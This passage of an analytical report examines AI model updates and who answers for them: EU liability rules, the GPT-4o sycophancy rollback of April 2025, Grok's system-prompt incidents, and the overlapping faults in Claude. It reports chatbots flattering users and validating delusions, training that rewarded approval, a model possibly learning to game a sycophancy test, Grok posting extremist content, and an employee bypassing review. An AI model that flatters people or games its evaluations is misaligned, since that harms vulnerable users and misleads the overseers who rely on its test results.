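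A plan could still restrict which sources the agent may use and require it to keep passing regular tests. The authors want regulators to define what evidence should trigger a reassessment when a change falls outside a plan. They also recommend that the EU's device database link each product's identifier to its software versions and later changes, which would help investigators establish which version a hospital was using.

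A plan might not have prevented the missed clot. If its tests used only the original prompt, the new weights could have passed, since the clot was still on the list of five. To catch the problem, the supplier would have had to test the prompts its customers were using.

### Who is liable after an update

The Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) replaces rules from 1985, which still apply to products marketed before 9 December 2026. Member states must write the directive into national law by that date. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a patient generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. The woman's claim against the supplier could therefore depend on where she was treated.

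The directive makes manufacturers liable without proof of negligence. An injured person still has to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between them. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the hospital's computers or in the cloud, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In judging this, a court considers how the product's ability to learn or acquire new features after sale affects its safety. A company that sells a self-updating model can therefore be liable for harm caused by what the model learns later.

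Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product. The new directive removes this defence for software and updates within the manufacturer's control. If an AI assistant worked well in January but an update on 8 March made it defective, the supplier would still be liable. It could also be liable for failing to provide an update needed for safety. A repair does not count as an admission, because a better later version does not by itself make the earlier one defective.

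The manufacturer's control includes changes by others that it authorises or consents to. The hospital's edit, which shortened the list, was probably within the supplier's control if the supplier provided a page for editing the prompt and allowed such edits, but probably not if the contract prohibited them.

Under the directive, a person who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and supplies it or puts it into service is liable as a manufacturer. The directive takes its definition of "substantial" from product safety law where that law has one, so the uncertainty about prompt edits under the AI Act also affects compensation. It is also unclear whether the rule covers a hospital that used the modified assistant only on its own patients, because the directive defines "putting into service" in terms of commercial activity.

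If the rule did apply, the hospital could defend itself by showing that the defect was in a part it had not modified. It might argue that the weights ranked the clot too low. The supplier would answer that the clot was still on the list and that the hospital's prompt removed it. The patient could separately sue the hospital for negligence under national law, for example because it had not tested its edit.

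### What the patient can obtain and prove

Once the patient has sued and presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the supplier to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The disclosed evidence could include the history of the weights and the supplier's test results, but a patient who is still deciding whether to sue cannot get such an order.

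The court presumes that the product was defective if the supplier refuses to comply, or if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. According to the directive's explanatory text, such breaches include a lack of legally required logging. The AI Act's logging duties do not apply to medical devices until August 2028, so until then a patient would need to rely on a logging duty in another law.

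Another presumption applies if technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove her case after disclosure. She then has to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court presumes what she could not fully prove, and the supplier may try to rebut it. This considerably helps someone who cannot inspect a neural network, but she still needs some evidence that the assistant was responsible, because the doctor might have missed the clot without it.

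A company only has to disclose evidence it has, so a supplier that deleted the old weights during a routine update might not face the presumption that applies when a company refuses to disclose evidence. Logs may also be deleted before a patient sues. She usually has three years from when she knows about the damage, the defect and who is liable, but the minimum period for keeping logs under the AI Act is six months.

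If the supplier and the hospital are both liable under the directive, the patient can claim the full amount from either. If only the supplier is liable, the hospital's part in causing the harm does not reduce what the supplier owes her. The two organisations would then argue over their shares under national law.

The four replays would matter most in that argument. With the old weights, the clot was second on the list, where the doctor would probably have noticed it. When only the old prompt was restored, it was fourth, and the doctor might have ignored it. That would make the supplier's update the more important cause. But if the supplier had deleted the old weights, nobody could rerun the two cases in the left-hand column, and the hospital would struggle to prove that its shorter list had been safe until 8 March.

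## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 and its reversal

ChatGPT is a consumer product, so OpenAI did not need a regulator's approval to retrain the model behind it in April 2025. The new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that the chatbot told a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists more worrying replies that users reported. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

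Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford told Fortune (2025) that it can reinforce people's mistaken beliefs about their health or finances. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the problem.

OpenAI described the sequence in a longer post-mortem on 2 May. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. After watching the early results for two days, it patched the system prompt late on Sunday and began the rollback on Monday.

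### How OpenAI made the update

OpenAI starts with a base model and trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Engineers test many small training changes separately and then combine them into one model.

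The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. In its post-mortem, OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy.

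Invented numbers show how two harmless changes can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on signals of what users like, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the users' signals have weight *w* and the main signal has the rest, flattery earns the higher reward when

0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* > 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*

which means when *w* is above one third. A change that gives the users' signals a weight of 0.2 leaves the honest answer ahead. A second change of the same size would also pass if engineers tested it alone. Together they raise *w* to 0.4, and training starts to favour flattery.

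OpenAI did not publish the real weights, and it called its explanation an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part". It also did not publish an ablation, which would have required training more models, each without one or more of the changes, and comparing them, because nobody can remove a training change from finished weights the way the pharmacy chain could have restored its old prompt.

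Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times, give a simpler account. They report that the company's teams examined the update and found that it gave too much weight to conversations users had liked. In its first statement, OpenAI similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. User feedback is therefore the most likely main cause, but how much the other changes contributed is unknown.

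An earlier explanation wrongly blamed the system prompt. After the Sunday night patch, Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the company had launched the update with a system prompt that had unintended effects. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the old and new prompts and at first also blamed the old one, which included the instruction to "match the user's vibe". OpenAI later confirmed that this phrase was not the cause, and other observers reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The mistake is easy to make because an instruction not to flatter can reduce flattery whatever caused it. In July, Georgetown Law was still listing McLaughlin's remark without the correction.

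### Why the review did not stop it

OpenAI reviewed the new version in four ways. It ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and safety tests, which could block a release but mostly covered harm by malicious users. Experts tried the model by hand. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares their reactions with those of people using the existing version.

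OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured it. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

They report that OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful and tested these on users. The most successful was known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

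But OpenAI's A/B tests also count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped train the model. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval, even if its advice is bad. Choosing the most popular of several candidates could only add to this bias. A version that wins by flattery, unlike one that wins by luck, would do just as well in a larger test.

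Whether users returned each day was also a doubtful measure. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had run a month-long study of 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use it more, but the result was a reason not to assume that a version people returned to was good for them.

Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because user trials were positive, and later called this "the wrong call". Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the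 discussion never reached the formal review. A company has less excuse for releasing a model with a fault it has identified than with one its testers only vaguely sensed.

### The new prompt and the rollback

| | New system prompt | Return to the previous weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Changed on the night OpenAI decided to act | About 24 hours |
| Reach | Changed the instructions but left the new weights in place | Removed every training change in the update, including useful ones |
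| Certainty | Untested over any long period with these weights | About a month of earlier use, with some known faults |

The new prompt told the model to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". OpenAI could change the prompt quickly because it is only text, but the model's weights still inclined it towards flattery. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report on a later model, acknowledges that prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's answers less than further training does.

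OpenAI could restore the previous version because it had kept the old weights and controlled the service people used, so no user had to install anything. That version had also been in use until a few days earlier and presumably still worked with the current software. OpenAI said the rollback took 24 hours because it needed to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. A service of this size cannot shut down while its servers load another model, so the operator has to move users gradually, and both versions were probably in use on 28 April.

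The rollback restored the old weights but not the exact earlier configuration, because OpenAI also adjusted the prompt of the model that stayed in service. The update had also changed when ChatGPT saved memories. Replacing the weights would not by itself delete memories saved during those days, and it could not correct advice that users had already received. Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had informed those users about the fault.

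The restored version, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify as GG, was released in late March and had a milder form of the same problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI did not go back further because doing so would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In March, Altman and other leaders had already had a warning about the chatbot's earlier behaviour, a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

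Which version OpenAI restored is disputed. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identifies it as a version from November 2024. The March version is more likely, because OpenAI called the restored version the "previous" one and its *Model Release Notes* list an update on 27 March as the last before April's.

### How far OpenAI kept its promises

In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let behavioural problems block a launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

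On OpenAI's new sycophancy test, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 in August 2025 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These are large improvements, but OpenAI had also used sycophancy scores as a reward in training. If the same scoring method produced the test results, the model may partly have learned to earn good scores, much as GPT-4o had learned to please users. The results from real conversations make this less worrying, though they also depend on how OpenAI identified sycophantic answers.

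OpenAI also began to publish results for dated versions of its default model. In October 2025, it compared the versions of 15 August and 3 October on new tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. An investigator can use such results to see whether a known fault became more common between two dates.

OpenAI's 2025 commitment to block launches on the basis of indirect measures, even when A/B tests looked good, is harder to assess. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on an August update to ChatGPT, reports that in simulated conversations about self-harm, 3.3% of the June version's replies broke OpenAI's rules, compared with 9.9% of the new main model's. OpenAI released the new model because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. That decision is hard to reconcile with the commitment. However,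 the simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, so the percentages do not describe normal use. The trials with real users were also better evidence than those of April 2025, because they checked for bad replies and not just approval. Still, conversations about self-harm are rare, and a small trial could miss an increase in bad replies.

The same report has sections on mental health and emotional reliance but none on sycophancy, though OpenAI may still test for it privately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that could block even internal use of a model. But OpenAI introduced these tests after a security incident, so they are weak evidence of whether the company would now stop a sycophantic chatbot.

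OpenAI's monitoring after release seems to have improved. In June 2025 the company withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after release because automated tools had detected more flagged content. Its record on announcements is mixed. The OpenAI release notes list known limitations for a voice update in June 2025, but entries on changes of tone in February and March 2026 describe only improvements. On 10 January 2026 the company unintentionally reduced how long a model thought when users chose the "Extended" setting. It corrected the mistake on 4 February and explained it in a note dated the same day.

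In July 2025 Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. The commercial pressure that had favoured HH continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and an internal memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

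### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. After users protested, OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. Some users had become attached to GPT-4o, and others told OpenAI that they needed more time to move their work or preferred the model's warmth. The agreeable style that worried safety experts was part of what these users valued.

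OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. One reason OpenAI (2026) gave was that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand if it covers all users, because those on the free plan could not choose it. People wrote on Reddit of their grief at losing it, according to ARY News' *OpenAI officially retires GPT-4o and legacy models* (2026).

Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface (API), so an outside investigator could test a version of the model. The test would not include ChatGPT's prompt and memory, and would not necessarily use the weights that had served a particular user. Retiring a model can also mix versions within one chat history. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, existing chats continued automatically on newer models.

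### Lawsuits and the question of which version

Many of the injuries that people blame on GPT-4o happened outside the few days when HH was in use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found almost 50 cases in which someone had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of these people died, and nine were admitted to hospital. Like the TruDi reports, these cases show only that harm occurred while the product was in use.

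Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died in April. The Times reported that the chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him practical instructions. The conversations began before the HH release, and OpenAI had also updated GPT-4o on 27 March, so he may well have used more than one version. His parents sued in August, and OpenAI then acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. That acknowledgement describes a general weakness and does not establish that it caused his death.

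By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful death suits, and more followed. In *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*, Carroll (2026) reports that a man with bipolar disorder filed a product liability claim involving GPT-4o, alleging that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a case in which a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits accusing OpenAI of negligence, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

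A plaintiff who blames the design of GPT-4o as a whole does not have to show that one update introduced the fault. In such a case, the rollback may be a weak defence for OpenAI, since it returned users to a version that Altman had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI can also raise defences that do not depend on the version. In a suit over the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, it argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

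Later safety changes could help either the plaintiffs or OpenAI. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the organisation Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o, though it still missed harmful patterns across long conversations. Plaintiffs could cite the improvement as evidence that a safer chatbot was possible, while OpenAI could answer that it learned how to build one only from later research.

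Comparing versions also cannot show what would have happened to a particular person. An investigator could give both models the same recorded conversation and compare their next replies, but could not determine how the user would have reacted to a different reply. The user might have written something else, closed the program or called a friend.

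## Grok's instruction changes in 2025

OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's flattery to changes in training. Three times in 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI blamed sudden changes in its chatbot, Grok, on instructions that it said should not have been there. Users can chat with Grok privately or get a public reply by tagging its account, @grok, on the social network X.

### February: sources to ignore

In February someone at xAI added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". X users found it because xAI let them view the prompt. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the company reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He blamed a former OpenAI employee who, he said, had not asked anyone for confirmation and hadn't "fully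 absorbed xAI's culture yet". Nolan says only that the episode was brief.

Removing the instruction may not have brought back Grok's earlier answers. Grok had named Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), it no longer did so in tests in April, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or some other hidden control. Different search results might also explain the change, since Grok searches the web and X.

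### May: "white genocide"

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone edited the @grok account's prompt. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, when users asked about a baseball player's salary or a streaming service's new name. According to The Decoder, New York Times reporter Aric Toler was the first to document these replies. They stopped within hours, and xAI restored the earlier prompt.

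xAI took more than a day to explain the incident. In a statement quoted in Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, it blamed an "unauthorized modification" and said someone had circumvented the code review process. xAI did not disclose who had made the edit or what it contained, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*.

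Grok's replies referred to an instruction to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real, but language models often make up such details. Better evidence came from independent researchers, who got similar replies when they put an instruction of this kind before a question (Informed Comment, 2025). Their test shows that such an instruction is enough to cause the behaviour, but not what xAI's prompt contained.

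On 15 May Grok also questioned how many Jews died in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests this was a side effect of an instruction to distrust mainstream narratives. Since the other replies had already stopped, xAI may not yet have removed all of the edit, or this fault may have had a different cause.

xAI promised three measures. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site that keeps a dated history of changes to files. It would prevent employees from editing the prompt without review, and it would set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock.

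### July: old instructions return

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code "upstream" of @grok, meaning code that runs before the model and helps prepare its input. According to the company's statement, which *groks instructies* reproduces, the update accidentally added eleven instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Malay Mail (2025) reports that X users and the Anti-Defamation League complained. xAI switched off @grok at 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, about 16 hours after the update.

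xAI says it noticed the replies that morning, so it left the account running for at least three more hours. The statement mentions monitoring by technical staff and feedback from users, but not the team promised in May. It describes tests that @grok must pass before a release without explaining whether the code update went through them.

The company's explanation changed during the week. It first wrote, through the @grok account, about updating the model "where training could be improved". On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). In its full statement, published late on 11 July, the company blamed the code.

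By then xAI had run ablations on the added text and picked out three instructions: not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of a post, and to reply "just like a human". The company said these instructions made Grok repeat and reinforce hate speech already in a thread. That fits Musk's remark, but xAI published no figures on how often each instruction had this effect.

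xAI had also made public changes to the prompt just before the incident. Over the 4 July weekend it told Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid politically incorrect claims, as PolitiFact recounts. The second instruction required such claims to be well substantiated. Many observers blamed these lines, and xAI later removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt. But the company's statement does not discuss them, so their contribution is unknown.

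### Did the model play a part?

xAI called the July cause "independent of the underlying language model". This is plausible if it means that nobody changed the weights that night. The company said that no other service using its models was affected, and users reported that the private version of Grok behaved normally. If those services used the same weights, the weights alone were not enough to cause the fault.

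The weights also mattered, because they determine how a model responds to its instructions. None of the eleven lines mentions Hitler or Jews. A model can connect "not afraid to offend" with antisemitism only through associations it learned in training, and a differently trained model might have answered the same posts with mild rudeness. Each extremist reply then became part of the thread and made another more likely.

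In *No, Grok, No*, the blogger thezvi doubted that the published instruction about political incorrectness could have caused the incident by itself. He was confident the same instruction would not have affected ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini this way, and he suspected xAI had recently fine-tuned Grok (trained it further on selected examples). Musk had announced on 4 July that the company had improved Grok "significantly". However, thezvi wrote before xAI disclosed the other instructions, and he did not report a test.

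In a suitable test, an investigator would replay the threads from 8 July on the weights in use that day and on an older snapshot, with and without the eleven lines in each case. The published prompt, search results and settings would stay the same throughout.

| When extremist replies become common | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| With the added lines, on both sets of weights | The lines triggered a weakness that the older model already had |
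| With the added lines, but only on the newer weights | The lines and the later training were both necessary |
| On the newer weights, with or without the lines | The later training was the main cause |

A second round without the holiday weekend changes would show whether they mattered. If the replies became rare on every other company's model as well, that would be further evidence that xAI's training had contributed.

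xAI's ablations covered only the instructions, as far as its statement shows. The company also replayed the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies, but it did so to check the repair. Outsiders could not do the full test, because they had neither the weights nor the complete inputs. Even a screenshot of a thread could mislead them, since users can hide instructions to Grok inside a post, as thezvi points out. The system was also changing quickly. xAI deleted the added lines and rewrote the surrounding code, and on 9 July Musk replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4, a release planned before the incident.

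### The Grok 4 repair of 15 July

Grok 4 soon showed two faults, which xAI described in a post quoted by Willison (2025). When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it reasoned that it was xAI's model and searched for the views of xAI or Musk.

The first fault shows how an incident can cause further problems after its original cause is removed. xAI had deleted the instructions behind the original posts, but people had copied and discussed the posts online, and a new model then retrieved those pages. Restoring older weights would not have removed the pages from the web.

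The second fault was that Grok 4 searched for Musk's views. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* found nothing in the official prompt that told it to do so. On contentious topics, the prompt asked for sources representing all sides. If the official prompt was complete, the habit probably came from training combined with access to a search tool. xAI still fixed both faults by editing the prompt, much as OpenAI had first tried to curb ChatGPT's flattery.

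### What the published prompts revealed

The GitHub files gave outsiders a dated record of the exact wording of Grok's instructions, which they had lacked in May. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*, xAI uploaded the line about politically incorrect claims on 6 July, two days before the worst posts. Readers could compare the new file with the old one and find a possible cause within minutes.

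But xAI then blamed text that was not in the published file. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that the line about offending people had never appeared in the file's published history. The line may have dated from before xAI began publishing its prompts, or it may always have been in a different part of the code. Either way, the upstream update changed what the model received without changing the public file. The upload date is also uncertain evidence of when the new lines took effect, because xAI copied its prompts to GitHub by hand and may have started using the new lines earlier. Informed Comment dates that update to 4 July.

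Willison called the manual process inadequate and wanted the files to update automatically whenever xAI released a new prompt. Automatic updates would fix the dates, but they would have caught the July fault only if the system had recorded the full text after all the upstream code had run. A log of that final text for each reply would be more useful to an investigator. xAI could publish just the instructions and keep the log private, since it would contain users' posts.

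In *Make The Prompt Public*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that companies should publish their chatbots' prompts. Editing the prompt is the easiest way for an employee to bias a chatbot, and an employee who knows the public will see the change has a reason not to make it. The group concedes that a company could instead bias a model through training, so it also wants companies to publish the values they train for. It would rely on legal penalties for lying and protection for whistleblowers to deal with companies that publish one prompt and use another. These measures could deter deliberate deception, but they would do little about July's problem, in which xAI may have believed its own file was complete.

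xAI appears to have stopped maintaining the files. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the GitHub project, showed the last change as six months old and rated the maintainers' responsiveness "Inactive". (The same page's summary still called the project "actively updated".) In a 2026 post on changes to Claude's prompt, Willison described Anthropic as the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products.

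### Who answers for an employee's edit

Babuschkin said of the February incident that "the system is working as it should", because open prompts had let users spot the problem. That is a fair defence of openness, but under the same system one employee had changed what Grok told the public without anyone else's approval. xAI decided who could edit the prompt and what checks an edit had to pass, so the employee's previous job at OpenAI does not explain the lack of approval.

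By May, xAI had a review process, but someone bypassed it. Release software that blocks every change until a second person approves it is a stronger safeguard than a written rule requiring approval. Engineers may still need to act alone in an emergency, such as to shut down an account that is praising Hitler. The software can allow this while alerting others and recording who made the change, when, and the exact text before and after.

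xAI could give the time of the May edit to within minutes, so it probably had some record of this kind. Because it published neither the text nor the findings of its investigation, outsiders cannot tell whether the employee acted alone or misunderstood a request, or whether a manager had approved the edit informally. An employee who deliberately evades a review may deserve dismissal, but the company is still responsible to users for a review that one person could evade.

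In July, xAI did not blame any individual. If the old instructions were already elsewhere in the code and the update only reactivated them, the person who reviewed the update may not have seen them. To catch them, a reviewer would have needed to see the final text the model would receive.

### The regulators' response

A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content in July after the chatbot insulted President Erdogan and the country's founder, Atatürk. On 9 July Poland's digital minister asked the European Commission to investigate Grok's antisemitic posts under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, according to Agence Europe's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts*. A Commission spokesman replied that X had to assess the risks from Grok because the chatbot was part of the platform, as Kroet (2025) reports in *EU Commission talking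 to X about Grok's antisemitic comments*.

On 19 September the Commission sent X a request for information that included questions about those posts, according to IT-Online. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches: deceptive design, poor advertising transparency and not giving researchers enough data. It opened a formal investigation of Grok on 26 January 2026, after the spread of sexualised images. According to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the investigation will examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the platform.

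The investigation was still open on 3 December 2026. By then, X had produced three annual risk reports, none of which mentioned Grok, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok in the reports because it is either part of X's service or a related system.

The Commission is also considering whether X should have submitted a special risk report before it introduced Grok functions with a "critical impact" on the platform's risks. It is unclear whether an edit to Grok's instructions could require such a report. Requiring one for every edit would delay urgent repairs, but X could reasonably be required to show in its annual report who can change the instructions and how it tests and records those changes.

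## Overlapping faults in Claude in 2025 and 2026

xAI blamed each of Grok's failures in 2025 on a single edit or update. Anthropic has twice had to explain a decline with several causes. In August and September 2025, and again in March and April 2026, users of its Claude models complained for weeks about worse answers, and each time the company eventually found three separate faults. Such complaints are not new. In 2023 users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, and the researchers Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on fixed tests.

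### Three server faults in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and customers reach it through Anthropic's service or Amazon's and Google's clouds. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the software that serves the models.

| Fault | What went wrong | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Ordinary requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; fixed on 4 September |
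| Corrupted output | Unsuitable tokens sometimes got a high probability, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25–28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
| Token selection | The software sometimes discarded the most likely token | Haiku 3.5, late August to 4 September; probably Opus 3, until 12 September; possibly Sonnet 4 |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. Anthropic gives no such shares for the other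 two faults.

The faults were hard to separate because each produced different symptoms on different models and platforms, so the complaints together looked like random decline. The timing was also misleading, because complaints jumped on 29 August, a few days after the updates that had introduced the other two faults. Anthropic did not at first connect the jump with the load-balancing change. Its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read, especially when users had not submitted them as feedback.

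The token selection fault appeared after engineers removed an earlier workaround. They had added it in December 2024, when they noticed that Google's chips sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero. They later found that some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so parts of the program could rank different tokens highest. In August 2025 they corrected this and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the top tokens. The bug occurred only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it also depended on what the chip had computed just before and whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic replaced the approximate method with an exact one that was slightly less efficient.

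Anthropic's explanation expanded as it investigated. In its first statement, which Willison quotes, it blamed one software rollout that had affected Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. On 8 September it reported two faults, according to IsDown's *Model output quality* (2025), a copy of the notice. Four days later it added Opus 3 to the affected models, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), and on 17 September it described all three faults. The early statements were incomplete, though the faults they described were real. When several faults overlap, engineers can stop searching too soon after a successful rollback, and continued complaints are a reason to look for another cause.

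Anthropic could not reproduce the token selection fault on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back anyway. That was sensible containment, but it did not establish whether the fault ever affected that model.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Claude Code is a program in which a Claude model reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced a month of complaints to three changes in this program and two related products. The changes did not affect developers who used the models directly through the API.

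On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Effort controls how much text the model writes to work through a problem before it answers. At high effort, the model sometimes took so long that the program appeared frozen. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and on 7 April Anthropic reversed the change.

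On 26 March Anthropic released a change meant to reduce the processing needed to resume old sessions. Its servers keep a processed copy of a recent conversation, called a cache, to avoid reprocessing the whole text for every message. This copy usually expires after an hour without activity. The program was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once at that point, leaving less text to process, but a bug made it delete all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn. The model still had a record of its changes to the code but not its reasons for them, so it repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The deletions also kept invalidating the cache, which probably explains why some customers reached their usage limits unusually fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

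On 16 April, when it released the new model Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt. The line limited the model to 25 words between tool calls (actions such as opening a file) and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

| Period in 2026 | Lower effort | Caching bug | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Yes | No | No |
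| 26 March–6 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7–9 April | No | Yes | No |
| 10–15 April | No | No | No |
| 16–19 April | No | No | Yes |

Under the default settings, only two of the three changes ever overlapped, for twelve days. But not all users followed this timeline, because some had chosen their own effort level and the caching bug affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour. Version 2.1.101 fixed the bug, so anyone still running an older version presumably still had it. An investigator would need each user's settings and version number to know which changes applied.

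### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Tests of the change in default reasoning effort correctly showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, and Anthropic judged this a good trade. It knowingly chose a default that performed a little worse, although its statement that it never intentionally degrades its models may be true of the models themselves.

The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and the staff's own use of the program. It appeared only in sessions that a user had left and resumed, so a test that starts a fresh session would not reproduce it. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from the investigators. One, on the order in which servers handled messages, ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers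 who installed the public version to check the complaints still saw nothing wrong. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

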